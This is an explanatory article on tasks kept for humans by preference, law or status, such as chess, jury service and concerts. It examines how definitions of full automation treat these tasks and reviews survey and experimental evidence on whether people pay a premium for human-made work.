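# Tasks reserved for humans by preference, law or status, and the limits of full automation

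## What is a human-only task?

A human-only task is one that people want, permit or count as done only if a human does it, whatever machines can do. Examples include playing in a live band and serving on a jury. The idea matters because the standard economic models of automation don't allow for such tasks. In all of these models, workers' share of income falls toward zero once automation goes far enough, as the economist Philip Trammell points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. Economists disagree about whether that prediction would still hold if some work stayed with people even when machines did it better.

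### Chess after the machines won

Chess is the clearest case, because machines surpassed humans early and completely. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Stockfish's developers say their free program is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware, and a later release, Stockfish 19, is stronger still.

Chess engines now win from positions that a master would normally resign. A version of Leela Chess Zero beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, by 14 to 2 in fast online games despite starting without one of its knights, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger handicap, with the engine giving up its queen and the human only a knight. The engine took more than 86 percent of the points in the first 300 games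 against strong titled players. The organiser then allowed slightly longer games, and the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finally beat the engine by 20 to 14.

People kept playing chess and watching other people play. In November 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju of India and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan met in Geneva to play for the world title. The general press covered the match, including Euronews in *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026). The playing site Chess.com had 35 million accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million members, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026).

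Most of these members play for fun on a phone, without buying anybody's labour. There is less evidence of paid demand. Chess.com's own *The Board Report* (2026) lists 3.9 million hours of broadcasts watched in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.6 billion games played, and Averre describes the game as commercially underdeveloped. Still, people spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch bots, as Trammell notes in his essay for Forethought, even though the bots play far better.

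Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion who is now deputy president of the game's governing body, told Averre that the title match is where everyone finds out "who's the best player on the planet". Everyone understands that he means the best human player, although a chess program running on a laptop is stronger. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes how the official broadcast from Geneva showed an AI move predictor and running estimates of each side's winning chances beside the players, so viewers could see a machine's assessment while they watched the humans struggle to reach their own.

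Understanding human-only tasks requires separating the outcome of a task from the process that produces it. In chess, the outcome is a series of good moves, and the process is two people trying to find them against a clock. Someone who wants only the outcome, for example to check whether an old opening is still sound, uses an engine, while a spectator wants to watch the process. For objects, the parallel distinction is between what a thing is like and its provenance, meaning who or what made it.

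Kasparov at first expected humans to keep a place in chess for a different reason. After his defeat he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a machine play as a team, because he thought the pair would be stronger than the machine alone. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the best existing engine over a hundred games without losing one, and it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. People who keep a role because they improve the outcome keep it only until the machine can do as well without them. The players in Geneva did not face that risk. Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, calls himself "the first knowledge worker to lose their job to a machine". This is only half right, because machines took over finding the best move but other people succeeded him as world champion.

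### Some terms from economics

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse takes blood pressure, updates records, lifts patients and sits with frightened ones, and a machine might take over only some of these tasks. The *automation share* is the fraction of tasks, usually weighted by pay, that AI can do or does. If AI does the tasks that used to earn $30 of every $100 in wages, the automation share is 30 percent. The share AI can do may differ greatly from the share it does. Robots can fold laundry, for instance, but they cost so much that people still do most of the folding. *Full automation* means an automation share of 100 percent, and what that includes depends on how one lists the tasks.

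The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and other property. Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. Suppose a country earns $100, of which workers receive $60. Machines then raise the country's income to $1,000, of which workers receive $100. Pay has risen by two thirds, while the labour share has fallen from 60 percent to 10 percent.

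The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily buyers or producers replace one input with another. If the price of live concerts rises by 10 percent relative to recorded music, and people cut concerts by about 20 percent relative to recordings, the elasticity is about 2 and concerts lose part of their share of spending. If people cut concerts by only 5 percent, the elasticity is about 0.5 and concerts take a larger share of spending than before. Much of the later argument depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Below 1, a scarce input limits total output, and economists call a task a *bottleneck* when its scarcity has this effect however plentiful everything else becomes. For example, if a human doctor must approve each operation, a hospital with a thousand robot surgeons can perform only as many operations as its doctors can approve.

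In writing about AI, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human work to doing all of it and more. By that definition, takeoff cannot be complete while some tasks are human-only.

### Three reasons for work to remain

The economist Daniel Susskind starts from the extreme assumption that machines can perform every economically useful task more productively than people. He gives three reasons why paid work could survive even then, though he doubts that any of them is guaranteed to last.

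One is comparative advantage, which he files under "general equilibrium limits" because it appears once prices and wages have adjusted to the new machines. It is easiest to see with numbers. Take an economy with two tasks, where an hour of work yields the following:

| | Reports written | Shelves stocked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The machine is better at both stocking shelves and writing reports. But it could write ten reports in the time it takes to stock a shelf, while a person could write only a fifth of a report in the time they take to stock one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for people to stock shelves and machines to write reports. An hour of human stocking saves half an hour of machine time, which is enough for 50 reports.

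The same numbers limit the wage. If an hour of machine time costs $60, an hour of human stocking saves the employer $30. Employing a person also has costs besides pay, such as supervision and insurance. Suppose these are $3 an hour, so the employer can offer up to $27. If machine time then falls to $4 an hour, the person's hour saves $2 and costs $3 before any wage, so the employer would not take the person on even for free. The ratio of shelves to reports has not changed, and in that sense the comparative advantage remains, but it no longer makes hiring the person worthwhile.

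In real economies, cheap machines make goods cheaper too, so a lower money wage may buy more than a higher one did. Trammell, in the Forethought essay, thinks that in the most straightforward model wages rise once machines can do everything people can, though he also considers it possible that they fall to zero. Susskind also cautions that showing some tasks would be left for people does not show that those tasks would pay enough to live on.

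A human-only task would still need a person even if machine time cost nothing. The match in Geneva needs two human players because a match against Stockfish would be a different event. Susskind uses the term "preference limits" for cases where people want a human to do the work, and he finds several kinds of motive behind them. Some are aesthetic, as when a visitor to the Sistine Chapel admires both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. Others concern achievement. Spectators like to see someone push against human limits and outdo other humans, so Susskind expects a race between two companies' robots to matter much less to people than a race between athletes.

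Empathy is the reason professionals most often give for why machines will not replace them, and Susskind thinks they give it too freely. Automated checkouts and tax software have taken over much of the work of friendly cashiers and reassuring accountants, because most customers just wanted the groceries or the finished return. He distinguishes between recognising what a person feels, which machines now do well and in many cases better than people, and feeling it along with the person, where he sees no progress at all. Empathy therefore limits automation only where someone wants the shared feeling itself, as a dying patient might want company from somebody who can grasp what dying means.

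The "moral limits" cover tasks that people believe a human *ought* to do, such as passing a serious criminal sentence or deciding to fire a weapon. This belief is different from a preference, since a defendant might prefer a fast and accurate machine for their own case and still hold that no machine should have the power to send people to prison. Susskind also includes aligning AI with human values here, since the usual view is that humans should do it.

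Many human-only tasks provide what Trammell calls a *human-intrinsic good*, a good or service whose value to the buyer depends partly on a human having provided it. Few such preferences are absolute. Someone who pays $5 for a hand-brewed coffee when a machine-made one costs $4 may not pay $40. The *human premium* is the extra amount a buyer will pay for the same output because a human made it. Where the premium is small, "human-only" describes a mild preference more than a barrier to automation.

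### What keeps the machine out

Susskind sorts human-only tasks by people's reasons for keeping them human. To judge how much work stays human, and for how long, asking what stops a machine from taking over is more useful. A moral conviction stops a machine only if it leads customers to refuse to buy, a legislature to pass a rule, or a community to decline to recognise what the machine has done. Tasks are therefore reserved by a buyer's preference, a legal rule or a status.

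Concert performance is an example of a task reserved for humans by preference. A hall is free to put robots on stage, and in time they may play just as well, but audiences pay partly for the fact that people are performing. Flying an airliner is reserved by law. Safety regulations require pilots in the cockpit, even though some passengers would gladly board a pilotless plane for half the fare. Changing the rule would immediately open the work to machines, at least on routes where passengers didn't object.

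Status reserves tasks for humans in two ways. First, only a human can hold certain offices, such as head of state. A machine could draft every speech and weigh every decision and still not be president, because being president means being recognized by other people as the person who holds the office. The world chess title works the same way, so chess is a case of both preference and status. Second, having human time at one's command brings prestige, because human hours are limited and everyone can see who is using them up. A billionaire's entourage may do nothing that robots could not do, and Trammell, writing for Forethought, lists an entirely useless entourage among the things people can buy to impress each other.

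Many roles are reserved for humans for more than one of these reasons, and the role of judge is reserved by law, preference and status. The law specifies who may serve as a judge. Many litigants want a person to listen to them. A judgment is binding because the person who issues it holds the office, and the same words from anyone else would be an opinion. If one reason no longer applied, the others might still. For example, if a parliament repealed the rule that judges must be human, people might still refuse to accept a machine's ruling as a verdict.

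Reserving a task for humans protects less work than it seems to, because the task can stay human-only while the paid hours it provides shrink to almost nothing. For example, an AI system could read the filings, research the precedents and write the judgment, and a human judge could sign it after ten minutes' thought. The judge would still hold the office and meet the legal requirement, but most of the judge's former working day would be gone.

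This leaves the questions of whether the automation share can ever reach 100 percent and, if it cannot, whether the remainder matters. AI researchers in a survey that Trammell cites expect the full automation of labour soon after 2100, but he suggests that one might rule it out from first principles, because some goods include a human provider by definition. The remainder could be insignificant, limited to a few champions and heads of state in an economy that otherwise runs without people. It could also be the only thing that stays scarce when machines have made everything else abundant, in which case even a small remainder might account for a large share of spending.

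## Is full automation a well-defined endpoint?

Whether the automation share can reach 100 percent depends on how people describe the tasks. If a string quartet's task is to fill a small hall with its sound, good loudspeakers already come close, and a better machine could match it exactly. But no machine can do the task, however well it plays, if the task is a concert by four human musicians. Trammell, writing for Forethought, includes the human in the task, even in a future where robots can play just as perfectly, or just as imperfectly if audiences prefer that.

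One could also describe the task as giving these listeners an evening for which they will pay $40. Whether robots can do it then depends on the listeners. Some might pay $40 to hear robots, others might pay nothing, and their tastes might change.

Any task can be put beyond machines by writing a human into its description, though. No machine can produce "a letter typed by a human typist", but that didn't protect typists, because offices only wanted the letters. A better test is whether anyone would pay less for the result, or refuse to recognise it, on learning that a machine had produced it. Concertgoers often would, so a human performer belongs in the description of a concert, but a typist doesn't belong in that of a business letter, because the recipient wouldn't mind a machine-typed one. The best-known definitions of full automation deal with human-only tasks in several other ways.

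### The survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Trammell's date for full automation, soon after 2100, comes from this survey.

The survey had two versions of the question. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both included instructions to ignore aspects of the work for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

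Under these instructions, jury service would count as automated if a machine could weigh evidence better and more cheaply than jurors do, even if every jury remained human. Legal barriers don't count either, since a ban stops people from using a machine without making it less capable. Respondents could therefore forecast "full automation of labor" for a year in which millions of people still had paid work.

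Trammell suggests that one might rule out full automation from first principles. His objection works against anyone who reads the survey date as the end of human work, as he says he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did in an earlier essay. But it doesn't apply to the question the researchers answered, because Grace and colleagues had already excluded the parts of work where being human is intrinsically an advantage.

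The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected too little progress, although they did better than forecasters with strong records in geopolitics. The 2023 answers also depended heavily on phrasing. The 50 percent point was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues asked in which year the chance for all tasks would reach 50 percent, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for the chance in each.

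The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) is hard to explain. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They note that respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Also, only the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people more cautious. In the preprint of the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought of occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

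Both questions excluded human-only work, so such work can explain the gap only if many respondents overlooked the exclusion in one question and not in the other. That could have happened if the word "occupation" brought judges and priests to mind, but there is a little evidence against it. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named an existing one that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, while the category that includes arts, entertainment and sports came fifth with 39. The researchers may have been thinking of their own jobs, but few of them seem to have had musicians or athletes in mind.

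The question about occupations is easy to misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the question's date requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, although Grace and colleagues had told respondents not to read it that way.

The same review, written in early 2026, treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts. Newer surveys ask different questions. Karger and colleagues asked economists about the labour-force participation rate, which is roughly the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that even if AI progress is rapid, the economists' median forecast for the United States in 2050 is 55 percent, compared with 62.6 percent in 2025. This forecast is compatible with machines being able to do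 every task by 2047, since most adults could still be working in 2050 because employers had been slow to change, machine time was scarce, or customers and courts wanted people.

### Davidson's percentage of cognitive tasks

In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines the endpoint of his takeoff model as AI that can readily perform 100 percent of cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. For a plumber, this includes working out why a pipe leaks and deciding on each movement of the wrench, but not the physical effort of turning it. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

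Davidson distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. AI can perform a task if one copy can do it. It can automate the task only if there is also enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it now.

To turn a list of tasks into a percentage, Davidson weights each task by pay in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it ÷ total pay people earn while doing anything

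He puts the world's annual pay at about $50 trillion. If people earned $500 billion of that while answering customers' questions, that task would have a weight of 1 percent.

Counting only cognitive tasks excludes some human-only work, such as a violinist's bodily presence on stage, which isn't something the brain does or anyone could supply remotely. But it still includes other human-only work. A counsellor who sees clients by video works remotely, so all of the counselling is cognitive, including whatever clients value only because a person is listening.

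Suppose an AI counsellor gives advice as good as a human's, but clients leave when they find out it is an AI. On a purely functional reading, AI can perform the task. But Davidson's word "readily" requires that switching to AI be profitable, and a practice without clients makes no profit. Customers' preferences could therefore limit which tasks count as automatable under his definition, and on that reading AI might never reach 100 percent.

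Legal barriers are easier to classify. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that AI might readily perform a task and still not automate it because of regulation or resistance from incumbents. He treats such barriers as delays between AI being able to do a task and being used for it, and his model omits these delays. He also answers five objections to measuring AI by a percentage of cognitive tasks, including that the economy keeps creating new tasks and that nobody could measure the percentage precisely, but none of the five is that a buyer might want a person to do the task.

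### Endpoints short of 100 percent

Some newer definitions avoid the difficulty by setting a threshold below full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, counts AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it surpasses the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's median date as 2050. Human-only work can't make this endpoint impossible as long as it accounts for less than a tenth of the tasks. Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it, so nobody can say what would prove the prediction wrong.

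The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose a milestone that covers a single occupation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Because the test depends on what the company would choose, it would reflect any preference for human colleagues. Companies probably have little such preference, since they mostly want research for its results. The same test could give a very different date for an orchestra, because audiences may prefer human musicians.

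### One economy, three ceilings

In a hypothetical economy, people earn 100 units of pay. Of these, 4 are for human presence itself, as with the musicians in the quartet. Another 5 are for work that the law reserves for licensed humans, although the customers wouldn't mind a machine. The other 91 are for work that anyone or anything may do. Machines then become able to match every human skill at a lower cost.

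| What the count takes into account | Maximum automation share |
|---|---|
| Only what machines can do | 100 percent |
| Also whether buyers want a human | 96 percent |
| Also what current law requires | 91 percent |

The machines are the same in every row. If the legislature abolished the licensing rules, the last figure would rise from 91 to 96 without any technical progress. It could also rise with the rules in place, if licensed people came to spend a tenth of the hours the work used to take, like the judge who only signs an AI system's draft. If pay follows hours, 4.5 of the 5 reserved units would then be open to machines, and the ceiling would be 95.5.

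"Full automation" is well defined as a claim about what machines can do if the term covers only the functional part of each task. Applying it to the economy also requires specifying whether it matters who or what did the work, and which country's laws apply.

A definition of full automation also needs a date for the weights it gives to tasks. Davidson fixes them at 2020 pay because the importance of tasks changes as automation proceeds. Work that machines do in large volumes, such as food production, tends to lose economic weight, while work that resists automation, such as healthcare and education, tends to gain it. Fixed weights make sense for tracking AI, since a system shouldn't appear to lose abilities when only prices have changed.

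Measures that keep the original weights can be badly misleading about how much human work remains. If the legislature in the economy above abolished the licensing rules, only the 4 units for human presence would be out of reach of automation. Machines might then make everything else so cheap that people bought far more of it than before with 60 percent of their spending, and spent the other 40 percent on human performers, hosts and teachers. Human-only work would receive 40 percent of all spending, but under the original weights it would still be 4 percent of the economy and the automation share would still be 96 percent.

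The old weights could also overstate the human-only share, which might fall to 1 percent if people spent their savings on still more machine-made goods. Trammell constructs a case in which even a very mild preference for human-provided goods eventually leads to workers receiving nearly all income, though he doubts that real economies will behave this way.

Fixed weights also leave out work that didn't exist in the base year. If people in 2035 earned a living by certifying that novels were written without AI, that job would have no weight, because nobody was paid to do it in 2020. Davidson treats new tasks in general as new uses of old tasks that AI can't yet do, and those old tasks become more important in his model as automation proceeds. He admits that new tasks still make his percentage less meaningful.

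### Possible repairs

Full automation remains reachable if its definition excludes the human-only part, as Grace and colleagues' did. In the example, removing the 4 units for human presence leaves 96. Machines could do all 96, including the 5 that only the law reserves, so the automation share is 100 percent. This definition suits a forecast about technology, but it doesn't measure the excluded part. The share would still be 100 percent if that part grew to 40 percent of spending. The boundary is also vague. Jurors are a clear case, but two respondents could easily disagree about whether being human is an intrinsic advantage for a nurse.

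Excluding tasks from a measure of automation can also make progress look more complete than it is. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI only on text-based tasks that language models can address. It projects success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a minimally sufficient standard, if recent trends continue. The projection is not an estimate of how much of the whole economy will be automated, because it leaves out all other work.

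Another way to repair the definition is to keep every task on the list but count only its functional output. A concert then counts as sound, and a trial as a well-reasoned verdict. This gives the clearest account of what AI can do, and it separates questions of ability from questions of value. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes this separation when it examines what still prevents AI from reliably automating most cognitive labour but takes no position on whether such automation would be desirable. The drawback is that the count includes work that nobody would buy from a machine. For example, by this measure machines had automated top-level chess long before Gukesh and Sindarov's match in Geneva.

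Reporting two numbers loses the least information. In the original example, these would be 100 percent for what machines can do and 91 percent for what buyers and the law would let them do. The lower figure would have to be reweighted as spending changes, and it would differ between countries and from year to year. Forecasters would also have to give up having a single endpoint.

It would also be difficult to measure, because payrolls don't show how much of a worker's pay is for having a human do the job. Suppose a restaurant pays a pianist $100 for an evening, and would pay $70 for a self-playing piano that sounded the same. Only $30 is a premium for the human, but the restaurant can't buy that separately from the music, so the whole $100 goes to a person. If all human-only jobs were like this one, 4 units of premium would mean about 13 units of pay, and the ceiling would fall from 96 percent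 to about 87.

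## Do people want a human when the machine is better?

Payroll records don't show how much of a worker's pay is for being human, so researchers have looked for evidence of this premium elsewhere. Some ask people which jobs should stay human. Others offer people something to buy and test whether the amount they will pay depends on whether a human or a machine made it.

### What people say

In *Performance or Principle* (October 2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, using quotas to match the sample to the census. Each person read the official titles and descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and rated each occupation twice. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) gives the wording of the questions. The first set began "Given current capabilities" and asked whether AI should assist the workers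 with their core tasks or take over those tasks completely. Respondents then answered again, imagining an AI that outperformed humans at the same tasks and cost much less.

A majority favoured automation in 30 percent of the occupations with today's AI, and in 58 percent with the better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance comes from doubts about how well AI performs and will fade as AI improves, according to their abstract, which the economics blog Market Design reposted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

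They also wanted to find the objections that wouldn't fade, so they built a scale of moral repugnance. Respondents said how far they agreed with seven statements about an occupation, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". The average answer gives a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. Friis and Riley counted an occupation as morally off-limits only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval around its average score lay above 4. About 12 percent of occupations, or roughly 113 of the 940, passed that test. These are some of the highest and lowest scores:

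| High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|
| Clergy (5.91) | File clerks (2.17) |
| Childcare workers (5.86) | Search marketing strategists (2.31) |
| Marriage and family therapists (5.64) | Transportation planners (2.38) |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers (5.62) | Switchboard operators (2.52) |
| Athletes (5.52) | Biostatisticians (2.54) |

The 12 percent depends partly on the size of the survey. It collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, so each score has a wide margin of error. An occupation with a true average of 4.3 would probably have been classed as ambivalent, while a survey ten times as large might have classed it as off-limits. The scores for clergy and childcare workers are far enough above 4 that the sample size hardly affects their classification.

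For 42 percent of occupations, there was no majority for automation even when the AI was better and cheaper. If this group includes all the off-limits occupations, as one would expect, that leaves 30 percent of all occupations where people neither support automation nor clearly find it repugnant. Public opinion would therefore allow machines to take over between 58 and 88 percent of occupations, depending on what happens to the undecided ones. These percentages give every occupation equal weight, whether it employs many people, like childcare, or few, like biostatistics.

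Friis and Riley found that occupations where the public resists automation tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many white and female workers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes "moral friction zones", where people reject AI even though it is capable of doing the work, and gives school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples. By contrast, people would accept more automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' jobs than the technology can yet deliver.

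People can also oppose being served by AI instead of a human without opposing AI itself. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, 94 to 96 percent of Friis and Riley's respondents endorsed AI as a tool to support human workers. Many people who want a human therapist would therefore accept one who leaves preparation and notes to AI.

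People draw such lines within their own jobs too. Downes and her co-authors asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write all of it, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A single score for "university lecturer" can't capture that distinction.

Objections may also mix concerns about performance with concerns about principle. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) each contributed to how acceptable the uses were, and together predicted 91 percent of the variation. Risk and benefit mostly concern performance, while unnaturalness is closer to principle.

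In an earlier version of the paper, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), having a robot care for an elderly parent scored 2.82 for acceptability, the same as being consistently rude to a voice assistant. Taking medical advice from AI without a health professional scored 2.98, and letting AI evaluate employees and decide on promotions scored 3.64. If people rated the care robot low partly because they feared it would drop someone, a safer robot would score higher, even among people who still found it unnatural.

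Some people hold convictions about AI that better performance wouldn't change. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by De Mello and colleagues, found that most participants didn't oppose using AI, but that most of those who did would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. These convictions seem to go along with behaviour. People whose moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), and the researchers sometimes measured the conviction more than a year before the behaviour. This order makes it less likely that people invented the principle to justify a habit, although another trait, such as a general dislike of new technology, could explain both. The figure also covers only people's own use of AI, and someone who never opens a chatbot may still buy songs that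 an AI wrote.

### What people pay

Survey respondents can say that childcare should stay a human job without having to pay for it. Parents who would have to pay several times as much for a human as for a machine might decide differently, so economists prefer to study how people spend their money.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that people will keep buying from humans because human work feels exclusive. He starts from the idea that people want some things more when others want them and can't have them. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested this idea in four experiments, none of which involved AI.

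In one experiment, people who had just earned $15 stated the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. They sat in groups of four, six or eight, and in some groups the experimenter publicly barred one, two or three randomly chosen people from buying. The median offer among those who could still buy was $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could. Imas bases his statement that willingness to pay roughly doubled on this result. The experiment had only 95 participants, according to Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies*. Imas and Madarász also describe the increase as nearly 50 percent, presumably because the average rose less than the median.

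The other experiments add evidence that the effect exists, but they don't show that it is larger. In an auction with 274 participants, each group bid for a single T-shirt. When the experimenter barred two people at random from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60 percent more on average than people in groups where all six could bid, although they had fewer rivals. Bids hardly rose when the experimenter barred the people who wanted the shirt least. So bidders seem to have cared about beating others who wanted the shirt, not just about being in a smaller group.

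Imas and Madarász then moved online, where nobody could show off, and sold prints of a painting by one of them. Offers from 446 buyers rose with the number of other people who might be shut out, unless the buyers knew that the others wanted the print less than they did. In the last experiment, 100 people said what they would pay if everyone could buy and if only 60 could. The median was 50 percent higher when only 60 could. Shutting others out therefore seems to raise what people will pay by 50 to 100 percent for goods worth a few dollars.

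None of this shows a preference for humans. A fashion house can get the same effect with a handbag made entirely by machine if it sells only 200 of them. Imas's argument works only if buyers also feel that human work is harder to copy.

Imas tested that with Graelin Mandel. People bid for physical art prints, and the experimenters varied how much AI had supposedly contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints but 21 percent to that of AI-generated ones. Imas thinks this is because people assume AI could remake anything it helped to make, however many copies are said to exist. His essay doesn't give the number of bidders or the prices.

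The 44 percent is how much more people would pay for a human-made print if it were the only copy, not how much more they would pay for human work than for AI work. Which print is worth more also depends on their starting prices. Suppose people would pay $20 for either kind of print when there are many copies. The only copy is then worth $28.80 if a human made it and $24.20 if an AI did, so the human artist earns $4.60 more. But if the AI's picture is better and people would pay $25 for it when there are many copies, its only copy is worth $30.25. That is more than the human-made print, even though exclusivity adds less to the AI print's price.

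Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses, therapists and others whose attention is part of what they provide. This has some logic, since nobody else can have the hour a nurse spends with one patient. But a patient may want the nurse without caring whether others go without, and bids for art prints can't show whether exclusivity matters to patients.

### The same work under two labels

Labelling experiments test more directly whether people care who made a work. Researchers give everyone the same picture, song or story, but tell some people that a human made it and others that an AI did. If the researchers assign the labels at random, any difference in the answers comes from what people believe about the maker.

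People usually rate work lower when they think an AI made it. Sheena Iyengar of Columbia Business School and her co-authors ran six experiments with 2,965 participants between 2017 and 2023, described in the school's *When Machines Mimic, Don't Create*. In one exercise, the school reports, participants valued art with an AI label 62 percent less than art with a human label. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a study in which consumers also valued art made by people more highly.

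The preference for human work often disappears or reverses when people aren't told who made it. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports on research in which listeners preferred AI-generated music until they learned an AI had made it. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reviews similar findings for visual art and poetry. In one study, people rated AI-written poems higher than human-written ones, but rated poems lower when told an AI had written them.

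These results suggest that many people care about provenance, but ratings don't measure how much they would give up for it. Abel and Johnson asked people to pay. They recruited 654 Americans and introduced them to the work of Jason Brown, a published author. Everyone read the first half of the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in Brown's style. Half the readers believed it was Brown's, while the other half knew that ChatGPT had written it.

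The story then stopped. Readers said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes (up to six) of dull copying work they would do for it. The experimenters drew a price at random and held people to their answers, so nobody gained by exaggerating.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest gaps for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But their offers for the ending differed from those of other readers by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work on average, and their reading time differed by about 2 percent. Abel and Johnson could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the AI label lowered the offers by more than 0.18 standard deviations.

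They also asked whether people would have offered a different amount if the story had come from the other kind of author. About 37 percent said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they find it more meaningful or care about writers' livelihoods. Within this group, people who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who saw the human label, but offered about the same money and time.

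This is the best evidence that people overstate their human premium, but it has limits. The stakes were small. Readers were already halfway through the story and may just have wanted to know how it ended, whereas in a bookshop they might never have picked it up. They also made their offers in private, and some people buy human-made things to be seen buying them.

Another limit is that each reader saw only one story with one label, which could explain much of the conflict with the Columbia results. Iyengar and her co-authors found that a human label made art seem more creative and valuable when it appeared next to art with an AI label, but not when nothing mentioned AI. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) also suggests that direct comparison matters. Its two experiments, a rating scale with 250 people and a forced choice between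 two works with 102, gave conflicting results, and the preference for human art emerged in the forced choice.

If comparison creates the premium, a large supply of AI work could help human artists by giving buyers something to compare their work with. But buyers would also compare prices. In the experiments, the human and AI versions usually cost the same, while in a shop the AI novel might cost $1 and the human one $15.

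People can also rate AI work lower for several reasons. Some value human effort for its own sake, while others may take the AI label as a sign of lower quality. For example, Abel and Johnson's readers rated the story as more predictable when they thought ChatGPT had written it. This prejudice about quality could fade as people get used to good AI work, as could the performance concerns in Friis and Riley.

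Moral disapproval may also lead people to prefer human work. In experiments that Scientific American describes, learning how AI art is made changed people's views on whether it was morally acceptable, but not how much they liked the images. Someone who objects to companies training AI on artists' work without permission might stop objecting if the artists were paid, so this kind of preference might not protect human artists from competition with an AI trained fairly.

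Labelling experiments also can't test the case that matters most for human-only tasks, where the machine's work is better, because they put different labels on identical work. The music study comes closer, since listeners sometimes preferred the AI's songs before they knew the source. Measuring the premium properly would require selling real human and AI work with truthful labels, and knowing how good each was without the labels.

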